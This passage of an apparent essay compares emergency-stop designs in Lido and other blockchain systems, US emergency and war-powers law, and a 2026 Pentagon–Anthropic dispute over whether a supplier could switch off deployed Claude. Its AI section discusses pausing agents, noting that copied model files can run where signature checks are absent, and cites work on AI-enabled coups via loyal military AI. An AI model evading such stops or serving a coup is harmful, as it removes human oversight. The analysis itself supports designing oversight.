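An outsider could also try to turn the narrower stop against a competitor by copying its keys and submitting them too, hoping the guardians would reject the competitor's keys as duplicates. *DSM 2.0* proposes treating the earlier submission as the original. Another attacker might submit thousands of bad keys to use up the money guardians spend on reporting them, so the proposal would charge operators more for each bad key than it costs to report.

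### Why pausing withdrawals takes three people

In 2023 Lido introduced GateSeal, a contract that let a committee pause withdrawals. Lido's *GateSeal* calls it "utterly reckless" to give a committee this power without safeguards. Three of the six members had to agree to a pause, and they could use the contract only once. The pause ended automatically after a fixed number of days unless token holders voted to extend it.

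A withdrawal pause does more harm than a deposit pause. A deposit pause leaves new ether idle, but existing customers can still leave. During a withdrawal pause, customers who need their money must sell their Lido tokens, possibly at a loss. Customers also lose their protection against the DAO, since they can no longer withdraw before a harmful decision takes effect.

A guardian's program can check a public record to see whether an operator has made a hostile deposit, but deciding whether a suspected flaw justifies freezing everyone's money takes judgment, so second and third opinions are more useful there. If each of six members independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, requiring three members to approve a pause instead of one reduces the chance of a hostile pause from 26% to 0.2%.

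The higher threshold makes pausing slower, because three people must reach one another and agree. On June 5, 2024, the committee held a drill for an imaginary vulnerability. *Lido's CircuitBreaker* (c4lvin, 2026) reports that the whole committee assembled and completed the simulated pause in 25 minutes. That is a good result, but a real pause might take longer if the emergency began at night or members argued about whether it was real.

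### Halts that expire

Lido has since replaced GateSeal with a contract called CircuitBreaker. Token holders approved the change in May 2026, and Lido's *Committees* showed the new contract in use by December. The plan kept the same committee under a new name. In April, before the change, the committee's threshold was three of six.

| | GateSeal | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause | 6 days at first, later 11 | 21 days, which the DAO can change to between 5 and 60 |
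| Number of uses | One, for all the contracts it covers | One for each contract, until the DAO grants another |
| When the committee's power lapses | After at most a year | If the committee goes a year without proving it can still act |

The pause grew longer because the DAO's decisions became slower. A vote takes five days, and a second vote takes another five if too few people vote in the first. The waiting period adds four days, and azat_s allowed seven more for investigation and preparation, for a total of 21 days. Each safeguard that slows the DAO therefore extends how long three people can freeze withdrawals.

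A shorter pause would also be dangerous because withdrawals resume when it expires, even if nobody has fixed the flaw. This makes an expiring halt fail-deadly. An on-chain vote needs the support of 5% of all LDO tokens, or about 50 million. Lido reported that active voting power fell from 88 million tokens in late 2023 to 64 million in late 2024. If active voting power fell by another quarter, to 48 million, a dangerous contract could restart because too few people had voted to keep it closed.

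The single-use rule stops a misbehaving committee from pausing the same contract repeatedly, but in GateSeal, a committee that paused two of eight contracts also lost its power to pause the other six. An attacker could have provoked a pause with a minor attack and then made a larger one on one of the others. CircuitBreaker avoids this by removing the committee's power only over the contract it has paused.

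GateSeal also had to be renewed every year, a deliberate inconvenience that its designers hoped would push the DAO to look for a better solution. The 2024 renewal vote finished only five days before the old GateSeal expired. After GateSeal had gone unused for three years, the designers chose a permanent contract with what they call a heartbeat, a message the committee must send at least once a year. A committee that misses the deadline loses its power to pause, and only the DAO can restore that power.

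Sending a heartbeat takes the same signatures as a pause, so it shows that at least three members still have their keys, but not that they will answer an alarm six months later. c4lvin also points out that the annual renewal made the whole DAO discuss its emergency powers, whereas a heartbeat may concern only the committee.

Regular expiry can also remove a stopping power that people still need. The council that protects ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, had a veto that was due to expire on July 24, 2026. Voters rejected avsa.eth's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, a proposal to extend the veto for two years, according to the proposal's documentation. A designer who uses expiry has to accept that voters may let the power lapse, on purpose or through neglect.

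### A deputy who can only pause

Optimism is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Its proposed *DeputyPauseModule* specification gives a deputy a key that can only trigger a pause. The deputy cannot move money, change the code or end the pause. The Guardian, an account that Optimism's security council controls, is responsible for restoring service.

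The deputy's role is to make pausing fast. Others decide whether a pause is justified, and the system should then be able to carry it out within 30 minutes. The specification assumes that those making the decision have a clear list of the cases that call for a pause. This assumption is hard to meet because attackers look for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

A thief who stole the deputy's key might try to prevent a pause by emptying the deputy's account so that it can't pay the transaction fee. Optimism therefore lets the deputy sign a single-use message that anyone can submit and pay for. The specification also suggests keeping copies of the key in several secure places in case somebody deletes it, although each copy gives a thief another target.

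Optimism rates an unauthorized pause as high severity, because it would block withdrawals until the Guardian restored them. It rates as critical a flaw that let the deputy do anything other than pause. This ranking explains why one key may be enough for the pause, since a thief who stole it would gain only the less harmful power.

### Stops that cost money to use

Designers can also discourage sabotage by requiring people to tie up money to stop an action. Under Lido's *LIP-28*, customers can delay a decision by Lido's DAO by locking up their Lido tokens. The delay begins once the locked tokens are worth 1% of all the ether in Lido, and it grows as customers lock more. Nobody has to decide which customers are trustworthy, because a saboteur must tie up as much money as anyone else.

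MakerDAO, the lending system behind the digital dollar Dai, made its emergency shutdown even more expensive. When it launched the mechanism in 2019, holders had to permanently give up 50,000 MKR tokens, about 5% of the supply, to trigger it.

A high price also discourages honest people, because whoever pays to stop a theft bears the whole cost while every customer benefits. Each customer may therefore wait for someone else to pay. The price works better for a long or permanent shutdown, which does great harm if it is mistaken, than for a brief pause that must begin within minutes.

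Lido now has four kinds of stop, and the threshold generally rises with the harm a wrongful stop could do. The Reseal Committee in the third row is meant to have the same members as the CircuitBreaker committee. It can end a temporary pause, and it can extend one only during a dispute between customers and the DAO.

| Who can stop something | Threshold | What they can stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
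| Deposit guardians | 1 of 6 | New deposits | Until the DAO resumes them |
| CircuitBreaker committee | 3 of 6 | Withdrawals and related functions | 21 days |
| Reseal Committee | 5 of 6 | The restart of a paused contract | Until the DAO lifts the pause |
| Customers | Tokens worth 1% of Lido's ether | Decisions of the DAO | Longer as they lock more tokens |

### What has happened when systems stopped

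A withdrawal limit and a pause contained an attack on Ronin, a blockchain for games, on August 6, 2024. A faulty upgrade had set the number of approvals needed for a withdrawal to zero, so the contract allowed withdrawals that no one had approved. The attackers took about $12 million in ether and digital dollars, the most that Ronin's link to Ethereum would release at once. Ronin's operators paused the link about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal, with some $850 million still inside. The attackers turned out to be friendly and returned the money for a reward.

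Other pauses have been precautions that proved unnecessary. On January 30, 2024, Liquid Collective, another service that pools ether, stopped its whole system after some validators shut down unexpectedly. An investigation found no security flaw and no risk to customers' ether (Liquid Collective, 2024). The operators had knowingly put protecting funds ahead of keeping the service running, so the pause was reasonable on the evidence they had.

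On March 3, 2026, Lido learned of a weakness in its link to another network, zkSync, and paused only deposits. According to Lido's *Batched Immunefi-reported Weakness Disclosure* (2026), withdrawals and transfers kept running, so customers could still leave while Lido prepared a repair. Nobody had exploited the weakness, and the only failed transaction involved 0.001 of a token.

The following month, a Lido investment fund had to suspend withdrawals as well as deposits. Thieves had attacked KelpDAO, another Ethereum service, on April 18, and the fund had about 9% of its money in KelpDAO's token (Miller, 2026, *Lido Finance Faces Challenges Following KelpDAO Exploit*). The pause could not recover the stolen assets, but it would have prevented the quickest customers from withdrawing in full and leaving the loss to everyone else.

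The most damaging halt was one that nobody could reverse. In November 2017, a user without any authority took control of a shared contract that Parity, a software company, had left without an owner, and triggered its self-destruct function. This froze about 514,000 ether, then worth some $150 million, in 587 digital wallets. The user said it was an accident.

The Parity user did not hold a legitimate pause key, but such keys can be stolen. Lido's incident list records that a data service run by Chorus One was compromised in May 2025. *LIP-5* had proposed that company as one of the first deposit guardians. A thief with a guardian's key could demand a ransom, or bet that the price of LDO would fall and then pause deposits. Under Lido's newer arrangements, a guardian can replace a stolen key without waiting for a vote.

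### The objection to freezing other people's money

People use blockchains partly so that nobody can block their payments, but a pause lets a few people block them. c4lvin asks how long a decentralized system can justify relying on a centralized stop. One answer, from the discussion of azat_s's proposal, is that this is justified as long as the system can fail faster than its voters can respond. A thief can empty a contract in seconds, while a vote takes days.

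Supporters also argue that the committee can do little with its power. It can't take money or alter a contract, and any pause ends after 21 days. These limits answer the fear of theft well, but they are less reassuring to users who fear losing access to their money, since someone with a payment due in a week could miss it during a three-week pause.

A pause on withdrawals is worse if the DAO is about to make a decision that customers want to escape. Lido therefore allows another body to lift the pause if withdrawals stay closed too long while customers are trying to leave. Its members come from three groups in the Ethereum community, and a majority of the groups must agree. This body can override a halt, just as a second launch vote could override a lone inhibit command in the first Minuteman design.

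Lido's developers have discussed ways to do without a committee. One is to let anyone pause the system by proving that it has broken a written rule that must always hold, such as a limit on the number of tokens. Another is to prove mathematically that the code matches its specification. But the specification may have gaps, and events outside the system can cause a disaster without breaking any written rule. For now, somebody has to recognize those cases and decide to pause the system.

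### What would work for AI

Limits on size and spacing would help in many AI systems. Suppose the power-grid agent has to repair 50 substations, and each repair takes an hour. If it works on all of them at once, a halt after half an hour leaves 50 substations half repaired. If it may start only one an hour, a halt leaves only one half repaired, and officials can check each repair before the next begins. But the job then takes about two days, and the attacker's code stays in each substation until the agent repairs it. Repairing them in groups of five would take ten hours, and a halt would leave at most five unfinished.

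A government could also copy Optimism's narrow key and Lido's heartbeat. A control-room engineer might hold a key that pauses the agent but can't be used to give it new instructions, and officials might have to prove every month that they can still use the stop. Lido's one-year interval would be too long for an AI system that can do serious damage in minutes.

Exact enforcement is harder to achieve for AI. Lido's ether exists only as entries in the record that the contract controls, so it cannot be moved any other way. An AI model is a file that somebody with access can copy and run on another computer, where no contract counts signatures. Requiring five signatures works only if every computer that can run the model checks them and nobody can switch off the check.

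A pause also cannot leave a blockchain transaction half-finished, because each transaction either completes or has no effect. But a pause could interrupt the power-grid agent partway through a repair, so its designers would have to build a way to finish or undo each one.

Judgment is the hardest part to transfer. A program can answer a deposit guardian's question within minutes because the answer is in a public record. Whether a military strike is lawful depends on who is at the target, what they are doing and how many civilians the attack might kill. Software can block a weapon's release until three officers have signed, but it cannot establish that they were right to sign.

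A halted strike also should not resume because a timer has run out. Automatic resumption suits Lido because customers get their own money back if the committee or the DAO fails to act. An armed drone that resumed its attack after 21 days without official instructions would be acting on old information and without a new decision. The strike should therefore stay halted until someone with the authority to order it approves it again.

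## Emergency powers that one president can start and Congress can rarely stop

Lido lets one guardian pause deposits and requires a vote of token holders to resume them. American emergency law, by contrast, makes starting easier than stopping. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone can declare a national emergency, but ending one against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of each house of Congress. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, or 357 people in total.

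An emergency declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has written into other laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), for example, allows the president to freeze foreign property.

### How Congress lost its easier stop

In the early 1970s a Senate committee set out to study what would happen if Congress ended the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found four emergencies still in force, including one President Nixon had declared over a postal strike.

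The 1976 Act left presidents free to declare emergencies but gave Congress an easier way to end them. It could do so by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. Senator Frank Church, quoted in LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976*, said that emergency powers would "remain on the shelf" for a future crisis, while Congress could always review their use.

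The Supreme Court undermined this design in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. A statute let either house of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable person to stay, and the House had done so in the case of Jagdish Chadha. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution does not meet this requirement because it is not presented to the president.

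In 1985 Congress therefore amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* points out that this raised the threshold for overruling an unwilling president from a simple majority to two-thirds in both chambers. A president now needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives to keep an emergency going. Every recent president's party has held more seats than that, so Congress cannot override a veto without votes from the president's own party.

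The Act has two other safeguards, both weak. One requires each house to meet every six months to "consider a vote" on every emergency, but Congress has treated this as optional. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but found no public record of another such review until 2005.

An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it. This default is a weak fail-safe because the president who declared the emergency, or a successor, decides whether to renew it. Presidents have kept the 1979 Iran emergency in force for more than four decades.

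By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. President Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency.

### The border and tariff votes

In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to spend military construction money on a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress tried again that autumn and failed.

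In 2025 Trump used emergency declarations under IEEPA to impose tariffs on Canada, Brazil and most other countries. The Senate voted four times that year to end these emergencies.

| Date | Emergency | Votes to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2019 | Border | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | Veto; House override failed, 248–181 |
| September–October 2019 | Border | Senate 54–41, House 236–174 | Veto; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
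| April 2025 | Canada | Senate 51–48 | House leaders prevented a vote |
| October 2025 | Brazil | Senate 52–48 | No House vote |
| October 2025 | Canada | Senate 50–46 | No House vote |
| October 2025 | Global tariffs | Senate 51–47 | No House vote |
| February 2026 | Canada | House 219–211 | Went to the Senate |

House leaders could prevent a vote even though the Act gives a committee 15 days to report and the chamber three more to vote. Each house controls its own procedure, so a majority of the House can suspend those deadlines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* describes how Republicans adopted a rule that barred debate on the tariff emergencies. When the ban expired in February 2026, the Speaker tried to extend it until August, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension. The House voted to end the Canada emergency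 the next day.

The prospect of a veto also discourages members from trying. One Republican who disliked the tariffs voted to keep them because a veto was certain, which made the vote only "a political thing". Members may even abandon a bill they once supported. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in January 2026 the House failed to override vetoes of two domestic bills that had originally passed by more than two-thirds, because many Republicans switched sides.

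The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs that Congress could not, ruling nine days after the House vote that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. But the ruling came a year after Trump had declared the Canada emergency, and it left him free to use other laws. Everett (2026) reported in *Why the Senate won’t vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* that Trump based new tariffs on a law nearly a century old, under which individual senators cannot force a vote. A president with several statutes to choose from can use the one under which his actions are hardest to stop.

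### A 60-day limit on wars

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto, has a better default as written, because a war is supposed to end if Congress does nothing. The president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending American forces into hostilities and must withdraw them within 60 days of the notice unless Congress authorizes the war. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. Authorization needs both houses, so a majority in either one should be able to stop a war by refusing to authorize it.

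The 2026 war with Iran shows how much this default depends on who interprets the deadline. American strikes began on February 28, and Trump notified Congress on March 2, which made May 1 the deadline. Congress had not authorized the war. On April 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock for the deadline "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7.

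Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains why this reading is hard to accept. The law also applies when hostilities are clearly imminent. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 American forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. Iranian forces reportedly attacked Americans more than ten times in the first two days of a naval operation that began on May 4. On May 7, the United States bombed an Iranian port and a coastal city. An American official said this did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

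Senators made a similar argument to the Justice Department's legal advisers in the *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, and counted the blockade itself as hostilities. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* also concludes that the administration violated the deadline.

Presidents before Trump also read the law generously. The Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya was too limited to count as hostilities. The Biden administration treated rounds of strikes on Iran-backed militias as separate events, each with its own 60-day clock. Both readings let a president continue military action without asking Congress. Anderson thinks Trump stretched the Biden reading further, because more fighting with Iran was plainly likely.

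The 60-day limit is supposed to restrain the president, but the president largely decides whether the clock is running. Courts could decide instead, but they have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the deadline without ruling on whether the president broke the law. Individual members of Congress usually lack the right to sue. Anderson thinks soldiers whom the president has ordered to fight would have a better chance. He also argues that the limit still has some effect, since presidents adjust the pace and scale of their operations so they can claim to be complying.

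### Simple majorities that could not end the war

The War Powers Resolution also contains the kind of stop that *Chadha* put in doubt. Section 5(c) requires the president to withdraw forces if both houses pass a concurrent resolution. Congress has never repealed it. Most lawyers think it is unconstitutional, but no court has ruled on it.

On June 3, 2026, the House passed such a resolution on Iran by 215 votes to 208, and the Senate followed on June 23 by 50 to 48. According to Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, this was the first time both houses had passed one under the 1973 procedure. Under the law as Congress wrote it, the resolution would have obliged Trump to withdraw. A White House official told ABC News that the vote had "no significance" and blamed it on Republican absences (*Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of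 Trump*, 2026).

The majority was also fragile. Trump berated Republican senators at a meeting the next day, and the Senate rejected another war powers resolution that night, according to PBS News' *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (2026). In July, as the war escalated, the House passed a second resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one. The Senate rejected another on September 24, 49 to 50, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

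These votes may still matter in court, though a lawsuit would be a slow way to stop a war. Presidents defend their power to use force partly on the grounds that Congress has long accepted it. Anderson argues that a resolution passed by both houses is strong evidence that Congress has not accepted a particular war, and that it could make judges more willing to hear a case.

### Why one person may need to start

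Some emergencies leave Congress no time to vote. In November 1979 Iran announced it would withdraw its deposits from American banks, and President Carter froze them within hours. A debate in Congress would have given Iran time to move the money. A president may also have to respond to an attack while Congress is away. *Senate Report 118-316* notes that the Supreme Court has recognized limited presidential power to answer a foreign attack.

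Carter's need to act within hours is a strong argument for a start threshold of one, but it has little bearing on how hard stopping should be. He could have acted just as quickly under a rule that didn't let the emergency continue for decades without a vote in Congress.

One can also argue for making emergency powers hard to stop. An enemy might wait out a president whom Congress could overrule at any time, and banks might ignore an asset freeze they expected to end within a month. If a minority in Congress could end a necessary measure, it could threaten to do so unless it got something in return. Requiring a simple majority to end a measure would largely prevent such threats.

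### How emergency powers can help a leader keep power

*Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an article in the Yale Law Journal, warns that presidents face a growing temptation to invent crises because declaring an emergency has become so easy. The difficulty of ending an emergency strengthens that temptation, since a president who expects Congress to cancel a false emergency within a week gains little from declaring one.

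A low stop threshold gives no protection if the person it restrains can dismiss the people who can use it, as happened under Germany's 1919 constitution. Article 48 let the president rule by emergency decree, but a simple majority of the Reichstag, the parliament, could cancel any decree. When the Reichstag did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued a new version of the decree. In February 1933, after a fire in the parliament building, he signed a decree suspending civil liberties, which Hitler's government kept in force until 1945.

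Leaders who abuse emergency powers also need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and if enough of these people refuse, they can stop the abuse regardless of the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing them, especially if a head of state could make government and military AI systems personally loyal. Congress's legal power to end an emergency would then matter more, because fewer people would be able to refuse.

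### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, feared a cycle in which every terrorist attack would lead to new repressive laws that outlasted the danger. He proposed keeping emergencies quick to start but making them steadily harder to continue (Ackerman, 2004).

Under Bruce Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator", the president could act alone for a week or two, long enough for Congress to meet. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of Congress approved it for two or three months. The first two-month extension would need 60% approval, the second 70%, and every later one 80%. After six to eight months, just over a fifth of the members could end the emergency by refusing to renew it.

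Under South Africa's constitution, an emergency declaration lasts 21 days. A majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and further extensions need 60% support.

The numbers below assume that both houses apply each rule and that every member votes.

| Rule | Members needed to end an emergency that the president wants to keep |
|---|---|
| The 1976 Act as Congress wrote it | 218 representatives and 51 senators vote to end it |
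| The Act since 1985 | 290 representatives and 67 senators vote to end it |
| Escalator, first vote | 218 representatives or 51 senators refuse to extend it |
| Escalator at 60% | 175 representatives or 41 senators refuse |
| Escalator at 80% | 88 representatives or 21 senators refuse |

The border emergency would probably have ended at the first vote, since only 43% of the representatives who voted in February 2019 voted to keep it. The Canada emergency would have been closer, since 49% of the House favoured keeping it in February 2026. But members might vote differently if their votes decided the outcome. Some Republicans who opposed the tariffs saw no reason to anger Trump over a symbolic vote, while others may have felt free to defy him because their votes would have no effect.

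### Objections to the escalator

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) attacked Ackerman's idea of special rules for emergencies in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They distrusted talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger, even when the purpose was to protect it. The concern was serious because Ackerman's plan would have let the government detain suspects for a limited time without the usual evidence. He answered in *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman, 2004) that a temporary emergency was a safer way to give the government extra powers than treating terrorism as a war, which threatened permanent and far more extensive damage to fundamental rights.

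Frightened legislators may also approve anything. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House, margins large enough to pass every step of the escalator. Ackerman's design relies on fear fading before the later votes. The history of the Patriot Act, which expanded police and surveillance powers, offers some support for this. In October 2001, 84% of voting representatives supported the act, but only 59% supported its renewal in December 2005. However, that decline took four years, and the escalator would reach its 80% threshold in well under a year.

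The high final threshold also gives a small minority a saboteur's veto. The COVID-19 emergency lasted three years, and under the escalator 21 senators could have ended it before the first vaccines were available. Congress could avoid this by keeping the powers it still needed through an ordinary law, which would require the president's signature but not an 80% majority. But a president with a loyal majority could use the same route to get around the escalator.

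A statute would not bind a determined majority anyway, because a later Congress could repeal it. Vermeule's main objection to Ackerman's ideas on emergency powers, in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011), is that they are self-defeating. A constitutional amendment would protect the escalator better, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

### Requiring Congress to approve an extension

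Recent reform bills keep the part of Ackerman's idea that needs only simple majorities. The House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* (2024) would end an emergency unless Congress enacted a resolution approving its renewal. The president would want to sign that resolution, so the veto would no longer protect the emergency. A majority in either house could end it by withholding approval, and House leaders could end it by preventing a vote, the tactic that kept the tariff emergencies in force in 2025.

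A president might declare the same emergency again as soon as it lapsed. The *Article One Act* (2026), from Representative Roy's office, is meant to prevent that by restricting new declarations after Congress has failed to approve one.

India combined several of these protections after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi used an emergency from 1975 to 1977 to jail opponents and censor newspapers. A 1978 constitutional amendment requires both houses to approve an emergency within a month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members, and to approve it again every six months. A simple majority of the lower house can end the emergency at any time, and a tenth of its members can demand a special sitting to vote on doing so. This prevents the government's allies from keeping the question off the agenda, which is still a problem in Congress.

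## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who could switch off military AI

Congress has the legal power to stop a president's emergency measures but can rarely use it. In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic, a private company, of seeking a similar power over the armed forces, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called "veto power". The evidence in court showed that Anthropic could not switch off AI models it had already delivered, although it had other ways to limit what the military did with them.

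### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 its terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

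The Pentagon did not at first treat these two limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

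On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

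Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but government lawyers later conceded that he had no authority to do so.

### Michael's memo

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed the company's limits, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

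Michael later said that the approval role referred to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

Such a call would have raised the threshold for starting a prohibited use by requiring approval from one person outside the government. It would not have let Anthropic halt an operation or interfere with uses the contract allowed. The Pentagon still had reason to object, because an officer who needed autonomous weapons to respond to a sudden attack might have had only minutes to reach a company executive and explain a secret situation.

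Michael's other evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. News reports in the case record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. But Anthropic did nothing to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

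### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work described the technology in sworn declarations, and the government did not dispute their account. Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the recording system cannot block anything.

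The model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the new model before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

The government changed its argument after Anthropic explained this. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that the company would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW stands for Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name).

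Anthropic can withdraw models it runs itself, as it did after the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described that order as the government using export law to force the company to cut access. A supplier's technical ability to switch off a model therefore depends largely on whose computers run it. Michael's original fear would have been much more reasonable for a military that rented Claude through Anthropic's own service.

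### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law Hegseth had invoked in the case before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that the law targets covert acts and does not apply to a company that openly insisted on contract terms.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

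Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Both sides accepted that it could choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The appeals court's ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review designations under that law, and it upheld Anthropic's by two votes to one on September 25.

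The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this required no bad motive, so only Anthropic's actions mattered, even if its intentions were noble. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that the company shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber".

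They also disagreed with Lin about the motive, at least for this designation. They thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which the First Amendment does not prohibit, rather than for its opinions on AI regulation. But they said they had "no quarrel" with her reading of the other law.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts of subversion, and that the majority had stretched it to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Whoever replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

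Henderson has the better argument about the danger, however the statute should be read. The military can plan around a limit stated in a contract, but it may discover a hidden one only when a system fails in combat. A rule that treats the two alike gives suppliers less reason to disclose limits.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the other case, the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order had been on hold until the Washington court ruled.

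### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon kept removing Claude while the lawsuits went on. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, a military data system run by Palantir, had switched months earlier, and its users now had models from OpenAI and xAI.

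Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Using several suppliers weakens each one's power to block a use by refusing it. If each supplier has a 20% chance of refusing a particular use of its models, the military has a 20% chance of losing that use when it has one supplier. With three interchangeable suppliers that decide independently, it loses the use only if all three refuse, which has a 0.8% chance of happening.

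But suppliers of different parts have the opposite effect. If a weapon needs software from ten companies and each has a 5% chance of forbidding a particular use, there is a 40% chance that at least one will forbid it. The Pentagon's demand for identical "all lawful uses" terms makes the most sense for such systems, when no other company could quickly supply the missing part.

### Four powers in one word

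Hegseth's "veto" and Michael's "operational veto" ran together four powers that work at different times and call for different protections.

| Power | What a supplier could do with it | What the record shows about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical switch | Shut down or alter a model during an operation | It had no such switch for models on Pentagon systems |
| Contractual limit | Forbid a type of use in advance | It had two limits but could not detect or block violations |
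| Trained refusals | Make a new model decline some requests | It could train them in, but the Pentagon produced no evidence of hidden ones |
| Withholding later models | Leave the military with an ageing model | It could refuse to supply more, but offered to help with a change of supplier |

Only the technical switch can stop an action that has begun. A contractual limit restricts what the military may start, and it works only if officials obey it. Anthropic could have sued over a violation, but it would first have had to find out about a secret operation.

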